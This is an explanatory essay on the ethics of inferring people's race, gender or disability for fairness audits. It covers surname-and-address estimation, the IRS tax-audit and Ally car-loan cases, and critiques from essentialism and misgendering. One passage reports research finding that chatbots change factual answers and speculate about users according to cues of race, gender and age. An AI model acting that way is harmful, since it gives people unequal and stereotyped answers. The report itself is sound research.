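# The ethics of inferring race, gender or disability for fairness audits

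## How fairness audits come to guess race, gender and disability

A fairness audit compares a system's results or errors across demographic groups. An auditor has to know who belongs to which group, but organisations often lack that information. Many estimate it from data they already hold, such as names and addresses. This practice, called demographic inference, is controversial because race, gender, disability and sexuality are sensitive attributes, which are characteristics that expose people to discrimination and that the law often protects.

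LinkedIn, the networking and job site, uses AI to recommend jobs and to rank candidates when recruiters search. To check whether that ranking disadvantages Black members, its staff need to know which members are Black, but most members have never stated their race. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 6% of members in the United States have done so in a voluntary survey. These members chose to answer, so a gap among them may not hold for everyone else. LinkedIn's engineers tried to correct for that statistically. The corrected figures pointed in the right direction, but the engineers could not determine the size of the bias. They now estimate race from surname and location, inside a system that encrypts the individual estimates and deletes them after use.

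Comparing the groups is mostly arithmetic. For a tool that flags people for review, an auditor can count the people in each group whom the tool flagged wrongly and divide by the size of the group. For a ranking, the auditor can compare people ranked next to each other. If recruiters keep finding that a Black candidate suits the job better than the white candidate ranked just above, the ranking places Black candidates too low.

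Auditors need race labels even when a system does not use race as an input. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) explain in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* that algorithms mostly discriminate indirectly, through variables correlated with traits such as race. A system without race data can therefore still produce a racial gap, which an auditor is unlikely to detect without labels.

### Asking, ascribing, inferring

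Auditors get labels in three ways, often in combination. Under self-identification, people state their own group, usually by choosing from listed options. This probably gives the most accurate labels, and it gives people the most control because they know they are being asked and can decline, as many do. Bogen (2024) notes in *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity*, a guide from the US civil-liberties group the Center for Democracy & Technology, that some communities refuse or misreport more often than others, probably because official data collection has harmed them before. Disability is also hard to record because people disagree about what counts as one, and stigma keeps some from mentioning theirs. Even people who answer don't fully control how they are labeled. LinkedIn, for example, tells members that it may file a written answer of "Korean" under "East Asian".

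Ascription means that another person assigns someone to a group, for example by looking at a photograph. US employers do this when they report the make-up of their workforce and an employee declines to self-identify. Airbnb, the home-rental site, did it to find out whether hosts turn away guests of some races more than others. It sent guests' first names and photographs to a research partner, whose staff recorded the race they perceived. For that question, a stranger's impression may be better evidence than the guest's own answer, because the host also acts on an impression. For most other questions, self-reports are better evidence. Bogen cites health-care research that found errors of up to 66% when comparing observers' records of race and ethnicity with people's own reports. Some attributes, such as sexuality, do not show in a photograph. Paying labellers also makes ascription too expensive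 for large datasets, and the people in the photographs may never learn that they were labelled.

Demographic inference uses statistics instead of an observer to estimate a person's group. It costs little and covers nearly everyone, because most people have a name and address on file. In US consumer credit, where the law bars lenders from collecting race data, it is one of the few ways to check a lending model. Its accuracy varies considerably by method and by group, and it gives people the least say, since nobody needs to ask or tell them. *Enabling responsible access to demographic data to make AI systems fairer*, from the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (2023), reported a poll of the British public in which 65% were comfortable giving their own demographic data to a third party that checks systems for fairness, but only 36% were fairly comfortable with organisations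 inferring it. People minded a guess about their age less than one about disability or sexuality.

### From surname and address to a probability

The standard US method for race is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. It takes a surname and a place of residence and returns a probability for each of six categories: white, Black, Hispanic, Asian or Pacific Islander, American Indian or Alaska Native, and multiple. The formula is:

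P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) ÷ [the sum of P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′) over all groups r′]

Here r is the group, s the surname and g the place. Both probabilities come from Census tables, as *How should we proxy for race/ethnicity?* (2022) describes. P(r | s) is the share of people with surname s who belong to group r, which the Census Bureau publishes for common surnames. P(g | r) is the share of all people in group r nationwide who live in place g. The analyst multiplies the two for each group, then divides each product by the sum of the products so that the probabilities add up to one.

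Suppose half the people with a certain surname belong to group A and half to group B, and that 3% of all A's and 1% of all B's live in a certain district. Multiplying the shares gives 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.015 for A and 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 for B. The probability that a resident with this surname belongs to A is therefore 0.015 / 0.020 = 0.75. Headcounts give the same answer. Of 2,000 people with the surname, 1,000 belong to each group, and 30 of the A's and 10 of the B's live in the district, so A's make up 30 of the 40 residents with that surname.

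P(g | r) is the share of a group's members who live in the district, not the share of the district's residents who belong to the group. Suppose that A has one million members nationally and B has ten million. The district then houses 30,000 A's and 100,000 B's, yet the answer for our surname is still 0.75, because half of the surname's bearers are A's, which offsets B's greater numbers. When a surname is too rare for the Census list, analysts substitute each group's share of the national population, and the surname drops out of the calculation, as *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) shows. The estimate for someone in the same district is then the district's own make-up, which for A is 30,000 out of 130,000, or about 0.23.

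The headcount version also shows that BISG works only if A's with this surname are as likely to live in the district as other A's. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2024), an earlier account of LinkedIn's method, gives a possible exception. Asian Americans named Kim may well be more likely to live in Los Angeles's Koreatown than Asian Americans in general. The paper's mock table of results also shows how far an address can outweigh a name, with a Johnson in a Puerto Rican ZIP code given a 0.89 probability of being Hispanic.

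*Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) found that the tools were more accurate when they used address as well as surname. It tested them on about 18,000 North Carolina voters who had stated their race on the electoral roll. Surname alone gave the correct race for 63.5% of them, and surname with census tract, a small neighbourhood unit, did so for 74.1%.

### First names, writing and behaviour

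First names can make the estimate of race more accurate. An extension of BISG multiplies by a third term, P(f | r), the share of a group's members who have the first name f. Gender is usually estimated from the first name alone. Some tools check in US Social Security records whether mostly men or mostly women have the name, and US lenders often estimate sex this way. The method depends on whose names are in the records. Pipal and colleagues gave one such tool 10,000 Chinese names in Latin spelling, and it could label only 3.8% of them.

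Large language models do not need such a table. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026) suggests that they learn to link names with ethnicity from the books and news reports in their training data, which often mention people by name next to their religion, nationality or ethnicity. In the North Carolina test, however, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, gave a usable label for only half of the voters. For most of the others, it refused or returned "Unknown".

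Text can reveal a person's group even without their name. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the full ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, along with each person's age bracket, gender and country. They used another language model, Llama 3.3, to remove the messages in which users described themselves. Llama then read the rest and wrote a short rationale followed by a label. Its weighted F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines how many labels were right with how many members of each group the model found, was 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. Always naming the largest group would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23. The first 5% of a history held most of the signal for gender and country. The filtering may have missed a few self-descriptions, but the rationales suggest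 that Llama also relied on indirect cues. Questions about Linux, software engineering or finance led it to "male", and fluent English without local slang led it to "American".

Requests for help are especially revealing about disability. For *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled Americans who use AI assistants. The participants mostly disclosed a need without giving a diagnosis. For example, they asked for a description suited to a blind person, or for date ideas at wheelchair-accessible places. A company that stores these practical instructions also stores information about the user's body.

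People's online behaviour can also give clues to a disability, even when they write nothing personal. White, Doraiswamy and Horvitz (2018), in *Detecting neurodegenerative disorders from web search signals*, trained a classifier on search-engine logs to identify people who later typed a query implying that they had Parkinson's disease. Its strongest clues included tremor in mouse movements, repeated queries and searches such as "hands shaking". It ranked a person who typed such a query above one who didn't about 94% of the time with 18 months of data, and about 82% with six months. A typed query is not a medical diagnosis, so the result is less certain than it looks. Morris (2019), in *AI and Accessibility*, reports that her team at Microsoft could infer from Twitter profiles and activity whether a user was blind.

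Assistive software is a patchier source. *Broken Access* (2026) reports that websites can detect some screen readers, programs that read a page aloud, when these run as browser extensions. But websites have no reliable general way to tell that a visitor uses one, the web developer Karl Groves argues in *"Should we detect screen readers?" is the wrong question*, a post he last updated in 2025. A company can see who turns on the accessibility settings in its own app. Under Bogen's distinction, an auditor who marks those users as disabled is making an inference, while one who only checks whether they run into more errors is using a proxy, without assigning anyone to a group.

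### Measuring, correcting and treating

Debates about inference often fail to distinguish three ways an organisation can use the result. One is to measure a gap in aggregate by adding up the estimates, comparing the groups and reporting a figure. This changes no decision about any person. At LinkedIn, Badrinarayanan and colleagues explicitly bar any estimate about a member from altering how the AI systems treat that member.

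A company can also use inferred labels to correct a system. Meta does this under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice over biased ad delivery. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2025) describes how the company uses BISG to estimate the racial make-up of the audience that a housing, job or credit ad has reached, and then adjusts the delivery. This doesn't require looking up any individual user's race. But the estimates influence who sees which job ads, so errors in them can affect those people as well as the audit's statistics.

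Inferred traits can also be used to treat individuals differently. Morris warns that health insurers could deny coverage because of an inferred disability, or that employers could keep job advertisements away from disabled people. Unequal treatment can happen without a deliberate policy. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) found that chatbots' answers on medicine, law and salaries shift with signs of race, gender and age in a user's writing. *DAIQ* (2025), an audit of 18 language models, found that even after neutral questions the models would speculate about who was asking, and their answers then leaned towards the matching stereotype.

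An argument for inferring these traits to measure bias therefore does not justify using them to decide how to treat people, and evidence of harm from chatbots or insurers does not by itself show that an audit is wrong. Keeping these uses separate is harder in practice than in principle. Bogen reports that LinkedIn infers the gender and age of all its users mainly for personalisation and advertising, but also for fairness work. Critics call this kind of reuse function creep, meaning that data is used beyond the purpose for which it was collected or inferred.

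### The objection from dignity, and five positions

Someone who loses a job or an insurance policy because of a guess suffers a material harm. Many critics also object to dignitary harm. This is a wrong done to a person's standing as an equal, or to their say over who they are, whether or not it causes material loss. In Zaman and Garimella's study, Llama labelled 165 of the 360 women as men, often because they had asked about technical subjects. If an auditor averaged such a label with thousands of others and then deleted it, the woman would lose no money or opportunity. She could still object that the method treated her competence as evidence that she was not a woman, and that nobody asked her. Assigning people to a group they do not identify with is misrecognition or, in the case of gender, misgendering. A correct guess may also wrong someone. For example, a gay man who has not come out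 to anyone has reason to mind an accurate label more than a mistaken one.

People take five positions on how to weigh these harms against undetected discrimination. Defenders of inference hold that discrimination stays hidden unless someone measures it, and that a rough estimate is better than none. Critics of essentialism object that inferring a person's group from a name or a way of writing relies on stereotypes and treats a social category as a fixed inner nature that its members share. Advocates of self-identification support the audit but want the labels to come from the people concerned. Supporters of anti-classification think institutions should not sort people by race or similar traits even with good aims, a view close to that of the French state, which rejects racial categories on principle. Others would estimate the gaps between groups without assigning any individual to a group.

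## The case for inference: discrimination that nobody measures stays hidden

People who defend demographic inference seldom claim that it is harmless. They compare it with what most organisations would do otherwise, which is to have no labels and run no audit. Their argument has four premises:

1. A system can disadvantage a group even if nobody tells it who belongs to that group.
2. The disadvantage becomes visible only when someone compares results across groups.
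3. Asking people for their group often reaches too few of them, and in some fields the law forbids it.
4. When nobody makes the comparison, the cost falls on the groups that already face discrimination.

They conclude that a careful estimate, used to measure the gap, does less harm than ignorance.

People sometimes expose discrimination without comparing outcomes across groups. Andrus and Villeneuve describe a cycle in which a company releases a system, users report something egregious and the company patches it. Google, for example, removed the tag "gorilla" after its software had applied it to photos of Black users. But complaints work best for failures that one person can recognise on sight. Someone who gets a letter from the tax office cannot tell that people of another race get fewer such letters. Interviews and small surveys catch some of what complaints miss, but they are unlikely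 to reveal a difference of one percentage point.

Missing labels can hide large differences too. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention requested the race of everyone treated for symptoms, but state and local agencies often left it out. According to Andrus and Villeneuve, these gaps largely hid how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latino people were until officials got better at collecting and inferring the data.

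### Why deleting the attribute fails

An organisation cannot avoid the problem by keeping race out of its system, because other variables carry much of the same information. Researchers call this approach fairness through unawareness, and anti-discrimination law mostly accepts it. A British algorithm for university admissions, for instance, rated applicants partly by the quality of their school, which put those from poorer schools at a disadvantage without needing data on anyone's background.

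Some engineers try to remove group information from inside the model. Many models turn each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and compute the prediction from that. Researchers can often recover a patient's demographic group from the representations of medical-imaging models, even those trained without demographic data. *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) tested methods for erasing this information and found that most well-known ones fail. The method that worked made the predictions worse and could widen the gap between groups. On Adult, a standard dataset for predicting income, a score for how well the model ranks people (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) fell from 0.89 to 0.79, and the difference in error rates between the groups rose from 0.28 to 0.40.

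A model whose representation holds no trace of the group has to flag the same share of each group, even when a disease is more common in one of them. Suppose 30% of one group and 10% of another have the disease. If the model flags 10% of each, it is wrong about at least 20% of the first group. If it flags 20%, it is wrong about at least 10% of each group. Whatever share it flags, the two error rates add up to at least 20 percentage points, the difference in how common the disease is.

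Parikh and colleagues also warn that recovering group information from a model does not prove the model is unfair. The model may have learned symptoms that are more common in one group. So an auditor who finds that a model encodes race still has to compare its results across groups.

### Why companies lack the data

Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2021), in *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, interviewed 38 practitioners at 26 organisations, mostly technology companies, about attempts to test products for bias. Almost all said access to demographic data was a significant barrier. Companies that collected their own data usually had data on gender and age. Few practitioners outside employment, health care and finance had data on race, so most did not test for racial bias. One practitioner, who worked in social media, said that people respond to every assessment by asking "Where's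 race?"

Privacy rules explain part of this. The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, puts race, but not gender or age, in a special category with extra safeguards. Few of the practitioners thought the regulation ruled out collecting race data, but their organisations, including many based in the US, generally preferred to avoid the risk. Companies also try to collect only the data they need, which makes it hard to request race data for an audit, because a team that only suspects bias cannot yet show that the data is necessary.

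Some companies also have reasons to prefer not knowing whether they discriminate. Practitioners said that a company that uncovers discrimination without a plan to fix it could be easier to sue. One person in finance said that US law permits an optional survey of customers, but very few answer it, and that getting more answers could increase the lender's liability. The lender used the few answers it had only to check estimates from other sources. Another practitioner said that regulators don't enforce the ban on sexual orientation discrimination in practice, because they know that lenders rarely have the data.

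Teams infer race, gender or disability mostly where they have no other way to test for discrimination. US lenders must collect race for mortgages and are nearly barred from collecting it for other credit, but they must not discriminate in either. For other credit, they follow the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, in estimating race with BISG. A compliance team then tests each model and sends it back if it discriminates. The engineers never see the estimates, which stops them from gaming the test but also keeps them from seeing how their models affect different racial groups.

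Outside finance, few of the practitioners' organisations used inferred labels, and they did so mainly for content, such as the skin tone in an image or the gender of an author. Practitioners in hiring, where employers already have the data, saw no reason to guess. One person at a social media company ruled out inferring race or sexual orientation without fully informed consent. One consultant thought inferred race could be the right measure where users react to the race they perceive in each other, but expected a backlash.

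These interviews only partly support the premise about asking. The law is the obstacle in US consumer credit, but at many other companies it is a lawyer's caution or fear of bad publicity, which managers could choose to overcome. Asking does not guarantee answers, as LinkedIn's 6% response shows. Still, "we had no choice" is a better defence for a car lender than for a social network that has never asked. Andrus and colleagues do not recommend simply making the data easier to get.

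### Who gets a tax audit

The strongest evidence for inference comes from the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which audits tax returns to check whether people reported their income and claimed their benefits correctly. The IRS collects no data on race and ignores race when selecting returns. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, nevertheless found that it audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. The team, which included economists from the IRS and the Treasury Department, used about 148 million returns for 2014, of which the IRS had audited about 780,000.

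The researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood, using the extended form of BISG. To check the estimates, Treasury economists matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, where voters state their own race. They did the matching in a separate, secured environment and left out voting history and party affiliation.

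The team then calculated the gap in two ways. One was a weighted estimator, in which each taxpayer counts towards the Black audit rate in proportion to the estimated probability:

Black audit rate = [the sum of probability × audited (1 or 0)] ÷ [the sum of the probabilities]

The other method was a linear regression, which fits a straight line to audit rates at different probabilities of being Black and takes the difference between the line's values at 0 and 1. Suppose the IRS audits 10 out of 100 people whose probability of being Black is 0.9, and none out of 100 people whose probability is 0.1. The weighted estimator gives an audit rate of 9% for Black people and 1% for others, a gap of 8 points. The regression gives 10 ÷ 0.8, or 12.5 points. About 100 of the 200 people are Black, so if all ten people audited were Black, the true gap is 10 points. The true gap lies between the two results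 if the IRS audits Black people more often than others with the same estimated probability, and audits people with higher estimated probabilities more often than others of the same race. Judging by the voter records, both conditions held on average.

The two methods gave estimates of 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points for the gap in 2014, a year for which the IRS audited only 0.54% of all returns. The results were similar for other years between 2010 and 2018, and when the researchers inferred race from neighbourhood alone.

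Most of the gap arose among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to workers on low and middle incomes. The IRS audits these claimants more than four times as often as other taxpayers. Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit, but that difference accounted for only about a fifth of the gap. Among claimants, the IRS audited about 3.0% of Black taxpayers and 1.0% of others. It also audited Black claimants more often than other claimants who had underreported their taxes by similar amounts.

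To find the cause, the researchers simulated different ways of choosing whom to audit, using nearly 72,000 returns that the IRS had audited at random and whose errors were known. Choosing the claimants who had underreported the most tax would have meant auditing 0.74% of Black claimants and 1.63% of others, reversing the gap. Choosing those who had overclaimed the most in credits would have meant auditing 2.31% of Black claimants and 1.23% of others. A model trained to predict overclaimed credits selected 2.84% and 1.09%, close to the actual rates. The IRS's main programme for selecting these returns looks for people who do not qualify for their credits.

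That target matters because the two kinds of mistake follow different racial patterns. Credit errors, which often concern who may claim a child, are more common among Black claimants. The rules probably contribute, because an unmarried person usually can't claim a partner's child and Black Americans have lower marriage rates. The largest sums of unreported tax come from business income, and the people who hide the most are disproportionately not Black. Auditing claimants with business income also costs more, at about $370 a return compared with $23 for other claimants, whose claims about children the IRS can check by post.

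Looking for a race variable in the IRS's software would not have revealed all this. An earlier analysis had raised suspicions by finding that the ten most heavily audited counties were mostly Black. But county averages could not show that the gap persisted among people claiming the same credit, or that the choice of target helped to cause it.

### What the IRS changed

The study first circulated in January 2023. That May the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, wrote to a senator that he was deeply concerned by the findings. In a letter to Congress in September, Werfel (2023) reported that the agency's own research had confirmed the general findings. He promised substantially fewer audits by mail of people claiming this credit and some others. The IRS had also changed how its risk score uses information on where children live, and it was testing two new ways to select returns.

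It is much less clear whether the gap has narrowed. In *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024), a subcommittee of the Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity called the changes promising but could not tell from the available data whether they would work. In *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration confirmed that the IRS was auditing fewer claimants, but found that the IRS had no results from its efforts yet and still had to define its process for reducing the disparity.

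How long the repair lasts may depend on funding. The advisory subcommittee reported that earlier budget cuts had pushed audits towards poorer taxpayers, because they drove out more of the senior staff who audit complex returns than of the examiners who handle simpler credit claims. The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump's Staffing Cuts* (2026) describes new losses of staff and revenue in fiscal 2025.

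The subcommittee also wants the IRS to collect race data so it doesn't have to rely on estimates. But Daniel Ho, who co-wrote the study, said in Bloomberg Government's *IRS Purge of Bias in Low-Income Audits Threatened by GOP Cuts* that response rates have plummeted when other agencies have made the question voluntary.

### Ally and the problem of whom to pay

The IRS study produced a statistic, but in the case against Ally, a large US car lender, federal agencies used inferred race to decide who should get money.

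Ally bought loans that car dealers had arranged. It set a minimum interest rate for each customer based on credit risk, then let the dealer add a markup and share in the extra interest. Because the law barred Ally from asking borrowers their race, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau estimated it with BISG. The bureau put the resulting probabilities directly into a statistical model of the markups instead of sorting borrowers into groups. The bureau and the Department of Justice concluded that Black borrowers had paid about 0.29 percentage points more in markup than similar white borrowers, Hispanic borrowers 0.20 points more, and Asian and Pacific Islander borrowers 0.22 points more. The agencies argued that credit risk could not explain these differences because the minimum rate already accounted for it.

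Ally settled in December 2013, although it said it did not believe there was measurable discrimination by its dealers. It agreed to pay an $18 million penalty and $80 million to borrowers in a case that covered more than 235,000 minority borrowers. Dealers could keep adding markups, but Ally had to monitor them for gaps and compensate borrowers if it found any. It later paid another $38.9 million for loans made in 2014 and $51.5 million for loans made in 2015.

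The agencies could estimate an average gap without knowing which borrowers were Black, but they had to identify individuals to send the cheques, and they used the same estimates to do so. Borrowers with a very high probability of belonging to an overcharged group would get a payment unless they opted out, while those with less certain estimates would have to confirm that they qualified. In 2015 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that some white borrowers could therefore be paid. Republican staff on the House Financial Services Committee called the method "junk science", and a study commissioned by a lenders' trade association argued that it overcounted Black borrowers.

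Selecting people by their estimated race can also miss people who should be included. *Addressing discretization-induced bias in demographic prediction* (Dong, Schein and colleagues, 2025) studied a commercial file that assigns each American voter the single most likely race. In North Carolina, the file undercounted Black voters by about 28%. For the same reason, a Black borrower with a common surname in a mostly white neighbourhood might never have received a letter about the Ally settlement.

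Critics are right that this is a weak basis for deciding who gets a payment, but that doesn't mean the bureau was wrong to measure the gap. Ally could have repaid everyone above a certain markup, whatever their race, or stopped dealers from setting markups at all. Repaying everyone above that markup would have cost more and sent money to many white borrowers, but the payments would have been based on the markup, and nobody would have had to guess a borrower's race. The agencies could also have asked every borrower to state their race before receiving money, though that would have given people a financial reason to misstate it.

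### Who decides what counts as bias

Other critics accept that audits need labels but doubt that companies will use them well. Andrus and Villeneuve argue that whoever holds the data also chooses the definition of fairness. Companies do much of their fairness work partly out of fear of lawsuits, so they tend to choose definitions that treat everyone alike and ignore why groups start from different positions. Insurers, for example, promoted "actuarial fairness", under which each person pays for their own risk. That made it look fair to charge some demographic groups more. A company could likewise adjust its system until it passes a test it chose, then advertise the result while its customers notice no improvement.

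Some practitioners interviewed by Andrus and colleagues had seen milder versions of this. One researcher's team found that a product worked badly for a certain group, and the policy team asked why they had tested for it when the company had no policy about that group. A substantial minority of interviewees had shelved work on groups their organisations did not expect them to test. Others said a company could abandon a fix if it would not improve business metrics.

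This objection applies to every fairness audit, including one where everyone has stated their own race. But it matters more when the labels are guesses, because defenders justify guessing by the good the audit does. If the company then changes nothing, people have put up with being guessed about for no benefit.

The IRS case shows how much depends on the choice of comparison. Even if the agency had been perfect at finding overclaimed credits, its selection would have produced a gap of about 1.1 percentage points between Black and other claimants, compared with the actual 2.0. Had the IRS used only that comparison, it could have reported that more than half the gap reflected real mistakes and kept the same target. The researchers found the larger problem because they also examined what would happen if the IRS pursued unreported tax of every kind. The team, which included academics from outside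 the government, published its findings. The IRS responded within months, but two years later the inspector general still had no results to report.

The regulator chose the comparison, and Ally disputed it but paid. Borrowers almost certainly would not have received that money without an estimate of race, but the further payments show that gaps kept appearing while dealers set the markups. Political support for this kind of enforcement also weakened, and in 2018 Congress revoked the bureau's guidance on car lending.

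In both cases, measurement led to some repair, with pressure from outside the organisation's management. A company that audits itself in private may face no such pressure. One consultant interviewed by Andrus and colleagues suggested that outside auditors should require companies to make a public, enforceable commitment to use the data only to combat discrimination. That would limit misuse but would not oblige a company to fix what it finds. Andrus and colleagues recommend that an organisation settle its fairness goals before it collects new data, and decide how to give its teams the power to achieve them.

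## The case that guessing a person's group essentialises and stereotypes

Some critics would object to guessing people's groups even if a company audited itself carefully, fixed what it found and deleted every label. They object to what an auditor has to assume about people in order to guess, and they often charge both that guessing essentialises people and that it stereotypes them.

The charge of essentialism is that the auditor treats "Black" or "female" as a property inside a person that an outsider with enough data can detect, as a laboratory detects a blood type. The charge of stereotyping is that inferring someone's group from their writing or behaviour requires a rule about how members of that group write or behave, and the rule will misclassify members who don't fit it. Either fault can occur without the other. An auditor who thinks gender is entirely a product of society can still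 label a woman as a man because she asks about Linux. A company that sorted people by their chromosomes would need no rule about behaviour, but it would be treating sex as a purely physical trait.

### Race as a relation

*Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2019) gives the fullest version of the essentialism charge. It argues that fairness research treats race as an attribute of individuals when it is a relation between groups. On this view, to be Black in the United States is to occupy a position that courts, schools, lenders and employers created and still maintain. Skin colour and ancestry matter because institutions attach consequences to them.

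Critics rely mainly on the history of the racial categories. In 1790 Congress limited naturalisation to "free white" immigrants, which left lawyers arguing over who was white. Before 1952, lawyers cited Iranians both for and against claims to whiteness. Nineteenth-century censuses counted "quadroons" and "octoroons". The census switched from interviewers' judgements to self-identification in 1960, and a 1977 federal directive set five standard groups for government agencies. BISG uses those five categories plus "multiple".

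A person's race can also depend on how it is measured. Hanna and colleagues adapt a table from the sociologist Wendy Roth that separates the race people name in their own words, the box they tick on a form, the race strangers see, the race they think strangers see, and physical features such as skin colour. These can differ for the same person, and self-reports can change over time. Americans whose income rises may become more likely to report a lighter race, while those who lose a job or go to prison may report a darker one. Such changes suggest that race is not a fixed inner property.

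The critics' practical worry is that analysts will mistake the category for the cause. If analysts report that race raises a person's risk of illness, readers may look for the explanation in Black people's bodies or habits when it lies in how others treat them. Auditors can also forget that somebody assigned the labels. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica set off the field's best-known dispute by comparing the scores that the COMPAS tool gave to Black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida. The race labels came from the sheriff's office, and one of the journalists told Hanna and colleagues that he did not know how the office had classified people.

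### Sex and the practices that make it up

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, make a related argument about sex. They criticise a method that many fairness researchers use to decide whether a gap is discrimination. The researcher draws a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, then asks what would happen if one arrow changed and the rest stayed the same.

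The standard example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the gap vanished within departments. It arose because women applied more often to departments that were harder to get into. A causal diagram of this case has one arrow from sex to admission, and a second path from sex to choice of department to admission. A researcher can hold the department constant and ask whether sex still makes a difference. This works only if sex would still be the same thing without its link to choice of department.

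Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that sex is partly made up of social facts, so it cannot be treated as a separate cause of them. They compare it to Catholicism. Someone could draw a diagram in which being Catholic causes a person to attend Mass and believe in the Resurrection, then ask what effect Catholicism has once those are removed. The question makes little sense, because Catholicism consists of those beliefs and practices, and a cause must exist separately from its effect. Similarly, they argue, part of what being a man or a woman means in this society is that more men apply to mathematics departments and that people associate mathematics with men.

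Their argument for this uses the example of an admissions officer who rejects applicants with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and unkind, but it lacks the distinctive wrong of sex discrimination, because earlobes don't affect how people are treated elsewhere in society. If schools also steered children with attached earlobes away from mathematics, earlobe shape would become a social status, and rejecting people for it would become discrimination. So anyone who thinks sex discrimination is a distinctive wrong already accepts that sex is more than a bodily trait.

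This objection concerns what analysts do with labels, however they obtained them, so it would apply even to an audit in which everyone had stated their own sex. In the study of US tax audits, for example, the researchers compared Black and other taxpayers who claimed the same credit. That comparison is useful, but calling the result the effect of race alone would be a mistake, because the difference in marriage rates that helps to produce credit errors is itself part of racial inequality. The researchers avoided this mistake by also reporting the overall gap.

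Hu and Kohler-Hausmann describe a Catholic named Clara who rejects the Pope and last went to Mass when she was six. The papacy is still a Catholic institution. Similarly, a society can associate software with men, but that doesn't make any particular programmer a man. A classifier that labels Clara a non-Catholic, or a programmer a man, treats a fact about society as if it had to be true of every individual.

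### Who decides a person's gender

Software that assigns a gender to people in photographs, video or sound recordings is the clearest case of essentialism. In *The Misgendering Machines*, Keyes (2018) examined 58 papers on facial recognition that either developed such software or used gender as a test case. According to the news site Vice, more than 90% of the papers treated gender as binary and more than 70% treated it as unchangeable. Of the papers specifically about gender, over 80% treated it as purely physiological.

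These assumptions leave no place for transgender people, whose gender differs from the one assigned to them at birth. They also poorly describe how people judge gender in daily life. Keyes cites sociological research in which people judged gender by posture, clothing and voice, then justified their judgement by pointing to the body.

A more accurate gender classifier would not answer the objection that many trans people have. *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?*, by Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham, reports interviews with 13 trans people. Several said that gender is internal, so no outward feature can settle it. One of the three who worked in technology thought that adding more categories would not help because the premise was wrong. On this view, people have authority over their own gender, and software that assigns them one makes a decision that belongs to them, even when it assigns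 the right one.

All 13 participants had serious concerns. Seven expected misgendering by a machine to be worse than misgendering by a person. Some of them pointed out that they can correct a person, and others that a computer's classification would seem more objective. Three thought it would be equally bad and three thought it would be less bad, including one who said she would conclude that the machine was stupid. None could think of a benefit to users.

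The interviews are weaker evidence about fairness audits. The participants were imagining the software, and the interviewers' scenarios came from marketing, security and robotics. Nobody asked whether they would accept a guess used to find out whether a company turns away trans applicants. One participant suggested using such software to study how gender exists in the world, which is closer to an audit. Hamidi and colleagues ask designers to tell people about gender recognition, let them opt out and let them define their own gender. They do not call for abolishing the technology.

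Most parents choose a name to match the sex recorded at birth, so a tool that infers gender from names depends on that record. Mihaljević, Tullney and colleagues (2019), in *Reflections on Gender Analyses of Bibliographic Corpora*, conclude that any assignment of gender by a third party, whether software or a human judge, denies that gender identity is subjective. On this view, having people label gender from photographs is as objectionable as inferring it with software.

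The argument that people have authority over their own identity is harder to apply to race. If race is a relation, as Hanna and colleagues say, then a person's own statement cannot settle it alone, because race depends partly on how other people treat that person. Someone who ticks "white" on every form may still experience the discrimination that Black people face. Critics who accept both the argument and this view of race need a separate reason, such as respect or accuracy, for giving self-identification priority for race.

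### When people adapt to the label

The Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking described another difference between classifying people and classifying things, which is that people can learn how others classify them and respond. A quark is unaffected by what physicists call it, but people may adopt a description, resist it or hide the traits that led to it. Their behaviour then changes what is true of the group, so the experts have to revise their description, and people may respond to the new one too. Hacking called this a looping effect.

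One person interviewed by Hamidi and colleagues already sometimes wears longer clothes or leans forward to hide his chest from strangers. He and another participant expected gender-recognition software to reinforce standards that trans people would then hold themselves to. If enough people changed how they stood and dressed so that the software would classify them correctly, its accuracy would rise, and its makers could cite that as proof that gender is visible in the body.

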